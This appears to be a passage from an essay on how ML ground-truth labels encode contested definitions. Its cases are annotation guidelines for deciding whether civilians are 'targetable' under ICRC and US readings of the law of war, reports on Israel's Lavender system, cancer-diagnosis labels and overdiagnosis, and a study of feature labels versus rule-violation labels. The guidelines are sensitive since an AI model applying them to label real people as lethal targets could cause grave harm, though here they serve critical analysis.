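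**How participation ends.** For the ICRC, a civilian's participation ends with the act, and a group member can leave without announcing it, for instance by staying away for good and returning to civilian life. The Department wants clear evidence that a member has left the group, such as a formal renunciation or a place in a reconciliation programme, and does not accept the passage of time alone. Hathaway and colleagues raise the serious objection that an armed group might kill a village lookout for giving a foreign army such evidence. The ICRC's rule is also hard to apply, because a quiet departure may leave no trace that an opposing army could see.

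### Two guidelines in yes/no questions

Annotators can't work from a legal treatise, so a project would have to reduce each reading to a few questions. The lists below are one way to do this, and neither the ICRC nor the Department has issued them. They assume that an armed conflict is under way and that the person is not a soldier in a state's army and has not surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or become helpless through wounds. A person is "targetable" if the law of distinction allows an attack on them at that moment, and "protected" if it doesn't. Both the ICRC and the Department presume protection in case of doubt.

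**Guideline A, after the ICRC**

1. Does the person have a lasting role in an armed group that consists of preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts? If yes, label "targetable".
2. If not, is the person's act likely to cause military harm, or death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects? If no, label "protected".
3. Does the act cause that harm in one step, or form an integral part of a specific operation that does? If no, label "protected".
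4. Is the purpose of the act to support one party by harming another? If no, label "protected".
5. Is the person carrying out the act now, preparing for it specifically, or on the way there or back? If yes, label "targetable". If no, label "protected".

**Guideline B, after the US Department of Defense**

1. Does the person belong to a hostile armed group, either formally or through the work he or she does for it? If no, go to question 3.
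2. Has the person clearly cut that tie? If no, label "targetable".
3. Is the person's act an integral part of combat, or does it contribute effectively and substantially to the enemy's ability to fight? If no, label "protected".
4. Is the person doing it now, preparing for it or returning from it? If yes, label "targetable".
5. Does the act belong to a pattern that the person has not permanently ended? If yes, label "targetable". If no, label "protected".

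Reducing the law to annotation questions leaves some of it out. The Department tells commanders to weigh many considerations, including how much the activity matters to the war effort and whether soldiers traditionally perform it. Question 3 of guideline B combines all of them into one answer. The ICRC likewise warns that its examples cannot replace a careful look at the circumstances. Even a correct "targetable" label does not determine how much force an army may use. The ICRC argues that killing someone can be unlawful if soldiers could easily capture him. This could apply, for example, to a man phoning target coordinates to an air force from a restaurant in a district that his enemy firmly controls.

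### Six people under both guidelines

An armed group is fighting a government. The truck driver and the software contractor work for the government's side, and the other four people help the armed group.

| Person at the moment of labelling | Guideline A (ICRC) | Guideline B (US) | Disagreement about law | Fact that could change a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian driver taking shells from a factory to a depot far behind the front | protected | protected* | none | where the truck is going |
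| Bomb-maker at home, near the road where the group plants its bombs, with no particular attack in view | protected | targetable | causal chain | whether the bomb is for a specific attack |
| Lookout watching the road during an ambush | targetable | targetable | none | whether he is watching for soldiers or for stray sheep |
| Fighter asleep between two raids | targetable | targetable | none | whether he has left the group |
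| Cook who lives with the group | protected | targetable* | who is a member | whether he also fights |
| Civilian contractor doing routine maintenance on the army's targeting software | protected* | targetable* | causal chain | whether the work is for a particular strike |

*An asterisk marks an inference from the general criteria. The other labels follow examples or categories that the ICRC or the Department gives.*

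If two annotators both use guideline A and label the driver differently, one of them is probably wrong about where the truck is going. A map or the driver's papers could settle it. If the truck is heading for a gun position at the front, both guidelines make the driver targetable. If it is going to the depot, the ICRC still regards the truck as a military objective. A commander may attack it, but must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm when judging whether the attack is proportionate. A dataset that gives truck and driver a single box and label cannot record that only the truck is a military objective.

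Two annotators who know everything about the cook's day can still label him differently, because one thinks that working for the group makes him a member and the other does not. The inference about guideline B rests on the Department's view that doing for an armed group what support troops do for a state's army is a sign of membership. A state's support troops include cooks, whom the enemy may lawfully attack.

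Both kinds of disagreement can arise over the bomb-maker. If the bombs are for an attack tomorrow morning, he is probably targetable under guideline A as well, because he is preparing a specific operation. If they are for general use, the disagreement is about law, and the ICRC's own experts were divided on it.

The contractor's labels are the least certain. The ICRC treats maintaining equipment outside specific operations as indirect support, and software seems similar enough for the same rule to apply. Hathaway and colleagues cite the US Army's legal school for the American view that a civilian adviser who works with troops every day to make a weapon more effective is a direct participant. A programmer who fixes routine bugs from an office abroad may do too little to meet that description. If he spends the evening loading the data for that night's strike, he is probably targetable under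 either view.

The guidelines agree on only three of the six people, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.18. A manager who saw that figure might suspect careless work and order more training, even if each annotator had followed their assigned guideline perfectly. Some of the six cases were chosen because they are hard, so this kappa doesn't estimate agreement in a real dataset.

### Time stamps and stated readings

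The lookout's label in the table holds only while he is on watch. Suppose he is a farmer with no lasting role in the group, who helps when his cousin asks him to. These are the labels for one morning, inferred from the same criteria:

| Time | What he is doing | ICRC | US, if this is his only time | US, if he does this every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:00 | sleeping at home | protected | protected | targetable |
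| 06:00 | walking to the hill to keep watch | targetable | targetable | targetable |
| 07:00 | watching the road | targetable | targetable | targetable |
| 08:30 | walking home | targetable | targetable | targetable |
| 11:00 | ploughing | protected | protected | targetable |

On the ICRC's reading, any label for this man is therefore incomplete without a time. The file would need to record when he did what, which a model trained on his face or phone number would not learn. On the American reading, the annotator also has to know what he did in earlier weeks, which no image from that morning shows. His history can matter on the ICRC's reading too, because he may have a continuous combat function if he has become the group's regular lookout. If he does, all five labels in the ICRC column would be "targetable". Annotators who agree on the law may still disagree about whether he has such a role,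 which is a question of fact.

Phones have made the time problem harder. In October 2022 several civilians in southern Ukraine saw a Russian cruise missile overhead, pointed their phones at it and pressed a button in an app called ePPO. Air-defence stations had the missile's position and course within seconds, and the Ukrainian military shot it down. Hathaway and colleagues argue that such a report is direct participation on either reading. On the narrow reading, participation lasts from when the user opens the app to make the report until the report is sent. On the broad reading, it might last as long as someone keeps the app ready for use. The app belongs to Ukraine's main platform for government services, which is on about 19 million phones. People also use the platform to file tax returns and renew passports. An "app installed" annotation could therefore mean almost nothing, or it could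 put a large part of the country's population in the target class.

A dataset also needs to state which reading its annotators used, especially if it combines labels from several armies. For example, one army might label 300 pictures of armed groups' cooks "targetable" while its ally labels 100 similar pictures "protected". A model that can't tell the two sets apart will minimise its loss by giving each cook a 0.75 probability of being targetable. That number is the first army's share of the pictures, but an operator may mistake it for 75% confidence in a fact about the cook, even though neither army was in any doubt. If the dataset records the reading used for each label, engineers can train a separate model on each set or leave out the cases on which the allies disagree.

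### The class "operative" in the Lavender reports

Six Israeli intelligence officers gave the account of Lavender, the Israeli army's reported software for rating Gaza's residents, in interviews, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The system's formal purpose was to mark all suspected operatives in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, according to +972 Magazine's *Lavender*. It marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and the sources told the magazine that the army relied on it almost completely during the first weeks of the war.

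In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), the Israeli military denies using an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It says its information systems are only tools for analysts, who have orders to examine each target independently and check that a strike would be lawful. It also told the Guardian, in a reply reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about military operatives, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

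RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, cautions that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. That is a reason to worry about such tools in general, but it does not measure Lavender's error rate. The reported account and the military's differ most over what happened after a name came up. But even on the military's account, a database of "military operatives" needs a rule for who goes into it.

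The formal class, suspected operatives of the military wings, closely matches the group covered by guideline B's first question. On the American reading, being part of such a wing usually makes someone targetable. The ICRC also equates an armed group with its military wing, but limits the wing to people with a continuous combat function. An operative who only keeps the accounts or repairs vehicles away from specific operations would be in the reported class but a civilian on the ICRC's reading. A low-ranking man may be a rifleman or a clerk, so the word "low-ranking" does not settle which he is.

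The training examples may also follow a different definition from the one in the official description. Someone who picked the "known operatives" from payrolls could include civil servants who worked for Hamas's government, and someone who went by phone contacts could include fighters' brothers. The model would then treat the habits of these civil servants and brothers as signs of being an operative, even though the class was still officially defined as "military wing". The ICRC rejects abstract affiliation and family ties as tests of membership because they so easily lead to error and abuse.

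The same choice determines what an accuracy figure for such a system would mean. Suppose reviewers check 200 people whom a system has flagged as operatives (the numbers here are invented). Intelligence files connect 170 of them with the group, so the reviewers report that the system is right 85% of the time. Of those 170, 100 have a combat role, 40 do support work in the military wing and 30 left years ago. The other 30 have no connection with the group. None of the flagged people without a combat role is taking part in an attack at the time.

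On the ICRC's reading, 100 of the 200, or 50%, are lawful targets. On the American reading, the share is 70% if the former members have clearly cut their ties, and up to 85% if none of them has. The reviewers asked about affiliation, and 85% is the correct answer to that question. Reporting it as the share of lawful targets would be a mistake, and the error would be largest for an army that had adopted the ICRC's reading. The check would also not measure how many fighters the system failed to flag. If the reviewers used the same files that supplied the training labels, it would not be an independent test of affiliation either.

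A human check before each strike helps only if the reviewer asks the right question. According to the excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source told the reporters that officers would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure the person was male. If that is accurate, the check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a male accountant, a former member or a man whose phone had once belonged to a fighter.

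## Malignant lesion: what a diagnostic label records

Whether an armed group's cook counts as a member depends on how one reads the law. Whether a mole is malignant seems to depend only on the mole. A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, looks at it under a microscope and reports what is there, and no treaty or army manual comes into it. But a "malignant" label can record three different things:

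| What the label records | Typical statement | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | "These cells have invaded the deeper skin." | a closer look at the tissue |
| Course | "Left alone, this would spread or kill." | leaving the lesion in place and waiting |
| Treatment | "Doctors should treat this as cancer." | evidence about harms and benefits, together with a view on how to weigh them |

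For a thick melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells, all three statements are usually true. For small, early lesions, some can be true and others false, because cells can look cancerous and never do any harm. A surgeon may also treat a lesion as cancer although she thinks it is probably harmless, because she won't accept a 5% chance of being wrong. A colleague with the same slide and the same estimate might accept that risk, and the two would then disagree about treatment while agreeing on the facts. Even a label for appearance involves some judgement of this kind, because somebody had to decide how abnormal cells must look before they count as malignant, and usually did so with patients' likely outcomes in mind.

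Patients care most about the lesion's course, which is also the hardest of the three to observe. If a surgeon removes a lesion and the patient is well ten years later, the operation may have stopped a cancer or removed something harmless, and the medical record looks the same either way. A bad outcome is more informative, because if a supposedly benign mole spreads to the lungs, the forecast was wrong.

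Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the patient. Statisticians can estimate how common it is in a population. For example, if a screening programme doubles the number of diagnoses and deaths hardly change, many of the extra lesions were probably harmless. But the estimate doesn't identify which ones, so nobody can use it to label individual images.

### How often pathologists agree

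Two large American studies from the last decade measured agreement on appearance. The earlier one, *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), used one slide from each of 240 breast biopsies, and 115 pathologists from eight states each read 60 of them. Three experienced breast pathologists had already read all 240 slides independently and settled their differences in meetings.

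The participants matched this panel on 75% of 6,900 readings. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue and 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells fill a milk duct but have not broken out of it. It was only 48% for atypia, an abnormal growth that raises a woman's later risk of cancer. The researchers had deliberately included more atypia and carcinoma in situ than pathologists normally see, so overall agreement is probably higher in daily work.

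The participants received no standard definitions and no instructions on whether to judge by appearance alone or to consider how doctors would manage the patient. Two of them could have seen the same cells and chosen different labels because one was describing tissue and the other was thinking about surgery. The panel's labels do not record how the lesions progressed, and Elmore and colleagues point out that there is no evidence that they predict patient outcomes better than the participants' labels. Machine learning researchers have nevertheless used labels of this kind. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* used three pathologists' consensus diagnoses of 240 digital breast slides, in the same four categories.

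The second study grew out of Joann Elmore's own skin biopsy, which three pathologists interpreted in three ways, from benign to invasive melanoma. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, gave 187 pathologists from ten states 48 slides each, out of a set of 240. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same slides again without knowing it. On average, the pathologists used ten different diagnostic terms for a single case, and 36 of them gave one slide 18 different names between them. The researchers condensed the terms into five classes, each with a suggested treatment:

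| Class | Examples | Suggested treatment | Readings that matched the expert panel | Readings the same pathologist repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | common mole, mild atypia | none | 92% | 77% |
| II | moderate atypia | removal with a margin under 5 mm | 25% | 35% |
| III | severe atypia, melanoma in situ | margin of 5 mm to 1 cm | 40% | 60% |
| IV | thin invasive melanoma | margin of at least 1 cm | 43% | 63% |
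| V | thicker invasive melanoma | margin of at least 1 cm, perhaps lymph-node tests and drugs | 72% | 83% |

The fourth column sorts readings by the panel's class and the last column by the pathologist's own first answer, so the two are not directly comparable. Since benign moles are much more common in practice than in the study, the researchers estimate that an expert panel would confirm about 83% of ordinary diagnoses, but only 26% of class II diagnoses.

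The repeat readings show that different definitions cannot explain all the disagreement. When two lawyers label the cook differently, each will probably give the same answer next year. But a pathologist who put a slide in class II gave the same slide that class again only about a third of the time, though he had presumably not changed his mind about what atypia is. Better definitions might reduce disagreement between readers, but they would not make an individual reader consistent.

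Grouping diagnoses by treatment is sensible because patients need to know what to do next. According to an editorial on the breast study, quoted in the clinical laboratory magazine CLP, tissue varies continuously from normal to cancerous, but prescribing treatment requires distinct categories. But a diagnosis can move to a different treatment class without any change in the tissue. For example, if surgeons began cutting narrower margins around melanoma in situ because of new trial results, its place in the table might change.

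### Labels for skin-lesion software

Pathologists still often disagree about lesions that fall between ordinary moles and invasive melanoma. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience to read slides of 792 suspicious lesions from eight German university hospitals. All eight agreed on 424 lesions (54%), but on only 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas. Kappa, in a version for more than two readers, was 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, compared with 0.73 for invasive melanoma and 0.74 for moles.

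The researchers offer the images and labels to other groups for research, so how they settled disagreements matters beyond the study. If at least five of the eight pathologists agreed, their diagnosis became the label. In the other 72 cases, the most experienced pathologist decided alone. He diagnosed invasive melanoma more often, and non-invasive melanoma less often, than anyone else on the panel, and 37 of the 72 cases went into the invasive class. He alone decided a third of the labels (34 of 103) for thin invasive melanomas, those up to 1 mm deep. He may have recognised invasion that the others missed. But the researchers did not compare the labels with the patients' later outcomes, and a different pathologist deciding these cases would probably have changed some of the labels.

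Skin-image datasets get their labels from three main sources, each of which covers a different selection of lesions. HAM10000, a 2018 public collection of about 10,000 images, uses all three.

The label here is a pathologist's diagnosis of a biopsy, so a lesion enters the dataset only if a doctor was worried enough to cut it. All 792 German lesions had made a dermatologist want to confirm or rule out melanoma, so the set includes benign moles only if they looked suspicious. The range of patients is also narrow. Dermatologists divide skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight, from palest to darkest, and 746 of the lesions came from patients with the three palest types and one from a patient with the darkest. A model's error rate on this set is therefore weak evidence about its error rate on ordinary moles or dark skin.

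In follow-up, a doctor photographs a mole repeatedly and labels it benign if it doesn't change. The doctor can therefore see how the lesion behaves, at least for a year or two. But follow-up produces almost no malignant labels, because a doctor who sees a worrying change will remove the lesion and send it to a pathologist. In a dataset that combines the two methods, "benign" may mean that a mole stayed the same, while "malignant" means that its cells looked dangerous to a pathologist.

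**Expert consensus.** Dermatologists can also label a photograph by agreement, without a tissue sample. They usually do this for lesions that look too ordinary to justify a biopsy. If a melanoma looks harmless to all of them, they will label it benign.

A hypothetical clinic combines these methods to label 1,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas. Its dermatologists biopsy 100 moles, including 18 of the melanomas, and label the other 900 benign by consensus. Melanomas make up 18% of the biopsied set, nine times their share of all 1,000 moles. In the full set, two melanomas are labelled benign. As with the shovels that annotators mistook for weapons, a model that repeats the error will score higher on accuracy against these labels than one that finds all 20 melanomas.

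### Adamson and Welch on overdiagnosis

Even perfect agreement among pathologists would leave a deeper problem, according to Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*. Adewole Adamson is a dermatologist, and Gilbert Welch studies the harms of medical testing. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A model learns by comparing its answers with pathologists' labels, "cancer" or "not cancer".
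2. Those labels describe tissue at one moment, but doctors and patients want to know whether a tumour is going to cause symptoms or death.
3. In early lesions, appearance is an unreliable guide to that. Pathologists disagree, and some lesions that meet the criteria for cancer would never do harm.
4. A model that learns the labels well will therefore call those harmless lesions cancer too.
5. Software lets doctors read more images and detect smaller tumours, so they will make more of these diagnoses.

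If 100 small lesions meet the criteria for melanoma but only 20 would ever cause harm, a model that classifies all 100 as malignant is 100% accurate, yet the patients with the other 80 may receive treatment they don't need. *Lost in digitization*, a systematic review of accuracy studies in digital pathology, distinguishes such overdiagnosis from false positives in the usual sense, because the lesions do meet the pathological criteria. None of the 12 studies it included reported the degree of overdiagnosis.

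A model trained on patients' outcomes, such as later spread and death, instead of diagnostic labels might pick out the most dangerous lesions. But it could not learn which of the others would have stayed harmless in the body, because surgeons had removed nearly all the lesions in its training data.

A second reply is that consistency is valuable in itself. In a passage that Health Imaging quotes, Adamson and Welch accept that algorithms will be more consistent than people, but say the algorithms "won't necessarily be closer to the truth". This may understate the value of consistency. If a patient's diagnosis depends partly on the day her pathologist reads the slide, researchers will struggle to find out whether the threshold for cancer is too low. With a steady threshold, they could compare patients just above and just below it, then adjust it.

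The German study suggests a limit to the fourth step. Its panel removed the melanoma diagnosis from 41 lesions and added it to 15 that the hospitals' pathologists had called moles. A model trained on the panel's labels would therefore probably diagnose melanoma less often than one trained on the hospitals' labels. The argument still holds, because the model would reproduce any overdiagnosis in the panel's threshold. But whether overdiagnosis increases depends on the fifth step, which is a prediction about how doctors will use the software. Adamson, in *AI Could Aid Cancer Diagnosis, but Caution Is Needed*, presents an increase as a risk, which seems to be the right strength of claim.

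Adamson and Welch do not want to abandon such software. In a newspaper article, the two doctors recommend training it to recognise an intermediate category between cancer and not cancer. They also suggest that patients should be more hopeful if pathologists disagreed about their early cancer than if the diagnosis was obvious to all of them.

### A thyroid tumour that lost the name of cancer

In 2016 an international group of experts removed the non-invasive form of the encapsulated follicular variant of papillary thyroid carcinoma from the cancer category. These tumours sit inside a capsule, but the nuclei of their cells look like those of ordinary papillary thyroid cancer. *Non‐Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary‐Like Nuclear Features (NIFTPs)* traces their status as cancer partly to a 1977 paper, which concluded from six cases that the follicular variant behaved like the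 ordinary kind. From then on, pathologists diagnosed papillary cancer mainly by the nuclei, whether or not the tumour was invasive.

In *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma*, Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues (2016) assembled tumours from 13 institutions. Twenty-four pathologists agreed on diagnostic criteria before learning how the patients had fared. All 109 patients with non-invasive tumours were alive and free of disease after 10 to 26 years. None had received radioactive iodine, and 67 had had only one lobe of the thyroid removed. Of 101 patients with invasive tumours, 12 had a bad outcome, including two who died of the disease.

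The group renamed the non-invasive tumours "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP, and the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the term in its 2017 classification. The new name still describes the nuclei but omits the word "carcinoma".

The follow-up is strong evidence that patients do well after limited surgery, although by a common rule of thumb, no bad outcomes in 109 patients is still compatible with a true rate of almost 3%. The follow-up is weaker evidence about how the tumours would behave if left untreated, because all 109 had been removed. Patients still need that first operation under the new name. *Preoperative assessment of NIFTP clinicopathological characteristics and its impact on avoiding overtreatment* explains that pathologists can diagnose NIFTP only after surgery, because a needle sample does not let them judge the capsule.

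Apart from the microscopic evidence, the group wanted the change to reduce overtreatment and spare patients the stigma of a cancer diagnosis. Its members included a psychiatrist and a patient advocate, whom Titus (2016) calls unusual choices. A psychiatrist can judge how hearing the word "cancer" affects a patient, but has no special skill in telling whether a tumour has broken through its capsule.

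A thyroid slide from 2010 may still carry the label "carcinoma". Whether that label was ever correct depends on what it recorded. As a description of the nuclei, it is as accurate as it was in 2010. As a forecast that the tumour would spread, it was probably wrong from the start, although nobody knew. As advice to treat the tumour like other thyroid cancers, it matched practice in 2010 but no longer does, because the class has changed. If a dataset stores only the word, its users cannot tell which of these the label means. It would help to store the features themselves, such as the capsule and any invasion, and the edition of the classification that the pathologist used.

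Replacing the old name with the new one throughout a file would be unsafe. Hospitals had submitted 138 tumours to the study as possible non-invasive cases, and the pathologists excluded 28 on review. Six of those 28 were invasive, and an automatic replacement would have removed their cancer label.

### The dispute over low-grade prostate tumours

Pathologists grade the growth patterns in prostate tissue from 1 to 5 and add two of the grades together. They diagnose cancer only at a score of 6 or above, so Gleason 6, also called Grade Group 1, is the lowest grade of prostate cancer. Current guidelines favour monitoring it over immediate treatment. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 50 experts met to discuss whether to keep calling it cancer but reached no final conclusion. The WHO's 2022 classification kept the word, and Netto, Amin and colleagues defend that decision in *Prostate adenocarcinoma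 grade group 1*. *Rethinking Gleason 6 Prostate Cancer* (Kovac, Weiss and Arap, 2025) proposes renaming it "prostatic neoplasm of low malignant potential".

Not everyone who wants to rename Grade Group 1 denies that it is cancer. Ming Zhou, a pathologist in CAP Today's *Experts debate the pros and cons of a ‘noncancer’ nomenclature change*, agrees with his opponent that it is. He would still rename it to help manage patients, because a biopsy leaves its behaviour uncertain. He says most such tumours have a good prognosis, but some may need aggressive treatment. He and his opponent therefore disagree about treatment and communication.

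Others base their argument on how the tumour develops. Clinical Services Journal's *Should doctors stop calling early-stage changes to the prostate 'cancer'?* quotes a supporter who would spare patients the diagnosis if the abnormality has "zero capacity to spread or to kill". That is a strong factual claim. *Long-term oncologic outcomes of patients with grade group 1 prostate cancer* reports that surgeons occasionally find that a Grade Group 1 tumour has grown beyond the prostate. Such local growth is a reason to ask for good evidence before accepting "zero", though it doesn't show that the tumour could kill.

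In 2026 Andrew Vickers and colleagues shifted the argument to the effects of the name. *Redefining Grade Group 1 Prostate Disease May Reduce Prostate Cancer Deaths* (Baranwal, 2026) reports their estimate that relabelling Grade Group 1 as a precancerous lesion would reduce overall deaths from prostate cancer. According to a JAMA Network release, they think defenders of the old name have to argue either that the change would hardly affect screening rates or that other harms outweigh the lives saved. The reasoning seems to be that more men would accept screening if it were less likely to end in a cancer diagnosis for a harmless tumour. If so, that is a reason to change the label even without new knowledge about the tumour. An engineer who wants a model to predict a tumour's behaviour should not treat such a change as correcting past errors.

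### What later outcomes can settle

Pathologists could revise the thyroid class because they agreed that a tumour's behaviour should count and had evidence of that behaviour in patients' records. Follow-up can also correct individual labels, mostly when a lesion labelled "benign" later spreads. It seldom shows that a lesion labelled "malignant" was harmless, because the lesion has usually been removed.

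No such follow-up could resolve the dispute over the armed group's cook. Even if observers watched him for ten years and saw him do nothing but cook, the two readings of the law would still give him different labels. A court or a new treaty could end the disagreement only by choosing a definition.

Doctors cannot avoid that kind of choice altogether. Even if a perfect study showed that 3% of untreated Grade Group 1 tumours would kill within twenty years, doctors would still have to decide whether 3% is enough to call all Grade Group 1 tumours cancer.

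## Labelling facts versus labelling rule violations

If a thyroid dataset stores each tumour's features as well as its name, someone can apply a new definition of cancer to the old cases. Rules seem to allow the same approach. Suppose an apartment building bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive, and the manager wants software to check residents' photographs. She could collect rule-violation labels by asking annotators whether each dog breaks the rule. Or she could collect factual-feature labels by asking three simpler questions, one for each feature, and write a line of code that reports a violation if any answer is yes.

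The argument for labelling features has four steps:

1. A rule names the features that make something a violation.
2. Annotators can report those features without knowing the rule or having an opinion about it.
3. The step from features to violation is pure logic, so a computer can take it without error.
4. The derived labels will therefore match those that careful annotators would give if they judged violations directly.

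Feature labels are also easier to reuse. If the manager later decides to allow large dogs, she can change the code and keep the labels. A guideline that splits direct participation in hostilities into the ICRC's three conditions relies on the same argument. The argument is weak where it assumes, without stating it, that people answer "Is this dog large?" the same way whether or not a rule depends on the answer.

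### Four invented rules

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested that assumption with four fictional rules, including the dog ban.

| Setting | An object breaks the rule if it has any of these features |
|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
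| Dogs in an apartment building | large; not well groomed; aggressive appearance |
| Comments on a forum | negative remarks about race, gender, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language |

The researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule and recruited more than 3,000 crowd workers in the United States and Canada. Twenty workers answered the three feature questions about each item without seeing the rule, and the researchers derived a judgement of violation or non-violation from each worker's answers. Another 20 workers read the rule, judged whether the item violated it and then marked which features were present. Each rule had 40,000 judgements in each condition.

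The feature questions produced more violations. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. When each object was tested separately, the labels differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with clothing and dogs in between. Significant differences were most common where the features were debatable. They appeared in 63% of the meals on which at least a fifth of the feature labels disagreed with the rest.

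The gap might have arisen because workers who read the rule also knew what the question was for. The same outfit can show a lot of skin for an office but very little for a party. The researchers therefore gave a third group the feature questions with some context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. On average, this group's labels still differed significantly from the rule-violation labels in all four settings. The context did not significantly change the feature labels for meals and dogs. For comments, it increased the share with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

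### One dog under both procedures

Here is an invented result for a photograph of a medium-sized, shaggy dog with its mouth open:

| Question | "Yes" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| First group: is the dog large? | 7 |
| First group: is it badly groomed? | 6 |
| First group: does it look aggressive? | 2 |
| Derived: did the annotator say yes at least once? | 12 |
| Second group: does the dog break the rule? | 8 |

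Three people in the first group said yes to two features, so the 15 yes answers come from 12 people. If the project stores the majority label, the feature procedure bans the dog and the direct procedure admits it, each by 12 votes to 8.

This dog would not count as significantly different, because with 20 people in each group, a result of 12 against 8 could easily arise by chance. A result of 20 against 14 would count, even though most people in both groups ban the dog. The 37.8% figure for meals is therefore the share with a significant difference between groups, not the share whose final label would change.

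The feature procedure can give opposite results from the same answers, depending on when the votes are combined. Balagopalan and colleagues applied the logic to each person's answers, as the table does. If the manager had first taken a majority vote on each feature, none of the three features would have reached 11 votes, and the dog would have been admitted. A dataset that keeps only the majority answer for each feature can't be used to reproduce the person-by-person result.

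### The effect on trained models

The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against rule-violation labels for new objects. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more objects as violations. The average drop in accuracy was about the same as from adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one raised accuracy by about 2%, while training the small one on rule-violation labels raised it by about 5.5%. Results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, so this comparison is less certain than the general finding.

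All these figures use the rule-violation labels as the ground truth. If the researchers had tested against feature labels instead, the models trained on those labels would probably have performed better. The experiment shows that switching label types between training and testing worsens performance, but it can't establish which set of labels is correct.

### Leniency, interpretation or error

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge violations give the object the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes it, but wrongly reporting a violation may harm its owner, so an annotator who worries about that harm will want to be surer before she reports one. If she thinks a dog is 60% likely to count as large, she might answer yes to the feature question but not report a violation. The researchers offer this as one interpretation and did not measure how sure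 annotators were. The rules were also fictional, so a wrong report could not have harmed any owner.

The two groups may also have understood the words differently. "Large" has no sharp boundary, and someone who has read the ban may take the word to mean "too large for a flat". The control with added context makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because knowing that a dog would live indoors is different from knowing that a ban depends on the word "large".

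Ordinary mistakes could add to the gap. If an annotator wrongly reports one absent feature in ten, and her mistakes are independent, she will report at least one of three absent features in 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of cases, and the code will record a violation each time. Such mistakes can't easily explain the whole gap, because workers who had read the rule also reported the individual features less often, in 11 cases out of 12. But they marked the features after judging the violation, and someone who had just admitted a dog might have been reluctant to call it large. In a smaller check, the researchers found no significant difference in violation judgements between workers who assessed the features before judging and those who did so afterwards. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference either.

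Which label is right depends partly on why the two differ. For software meant to reproduce human judgement, Balagopalan and colleagues prefer the rule-violation label, and they advise buyers at least to test a model on such labels before using it to enforce a rule. If the people who read the rule understood "large" as its author meant it, their label is also closer to what the rule requires. But they may have judged the dog's size the same way as the first group and wanted more certainty before banning it. In that case the manager should decide how much certainty a ban needs, and she can't do so if the workers' caution is already mixed into the labels. If the rule gave a weight limit, she should weigh the dog instead of relying on either label.

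The gap might reverse in other settings. An annotator for a school gun detector, where a miss can be fatal, may report more violations when she judges the rule than when she describes an object. The law of armed conflict presumes that people are civilians, so an annotator who applies it would tend to label fewer people as combatants. An annotator who has answered only "Is he carrying a weapon?" may never have applied that presumption.

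The experiment also omitted much of what makes legal categories hard to apply. Each rule had three features and required no specialist knowledge, and the researchers deliberately avoided features that depend on someone's intent. They also selected objects in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gaps they measured may be larger than those in an ordinary collection of photographs. The labellers were crowd workers, and professionals who apply a rule every day, such as judges or soldiers, might show a smaller or larger gap.

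A project can ask the same annotator for both facts and judgements and store them separately. In *NoRA* (2026), a benchmark on first-person video, annotators first write 5 to 10 facts about a scene, avoiding words such as "rude" or "irresponsible". They then link those facts to reasons, such as safety or privacy, that bear on what to do next. A reader can see which facts support a judgement, but the annotators might have described the scene differently if asked only to describe it.

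### Annotators' own beliefs or one imposed belief

Balagopalan and colleagues call their feature condition "descriptive", but *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) uses the word differently. There, a descriptive guideline invites annotators to apply their own beliefs, so the dataset works like an opinion survey. A prescriptive guideline tells them to apply one belief, whether or not they share it. A sociologist studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive guidelines, and a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues criticise projects that choose neither, because the resulting labels record neither a range of opinions nor a consistent policy.

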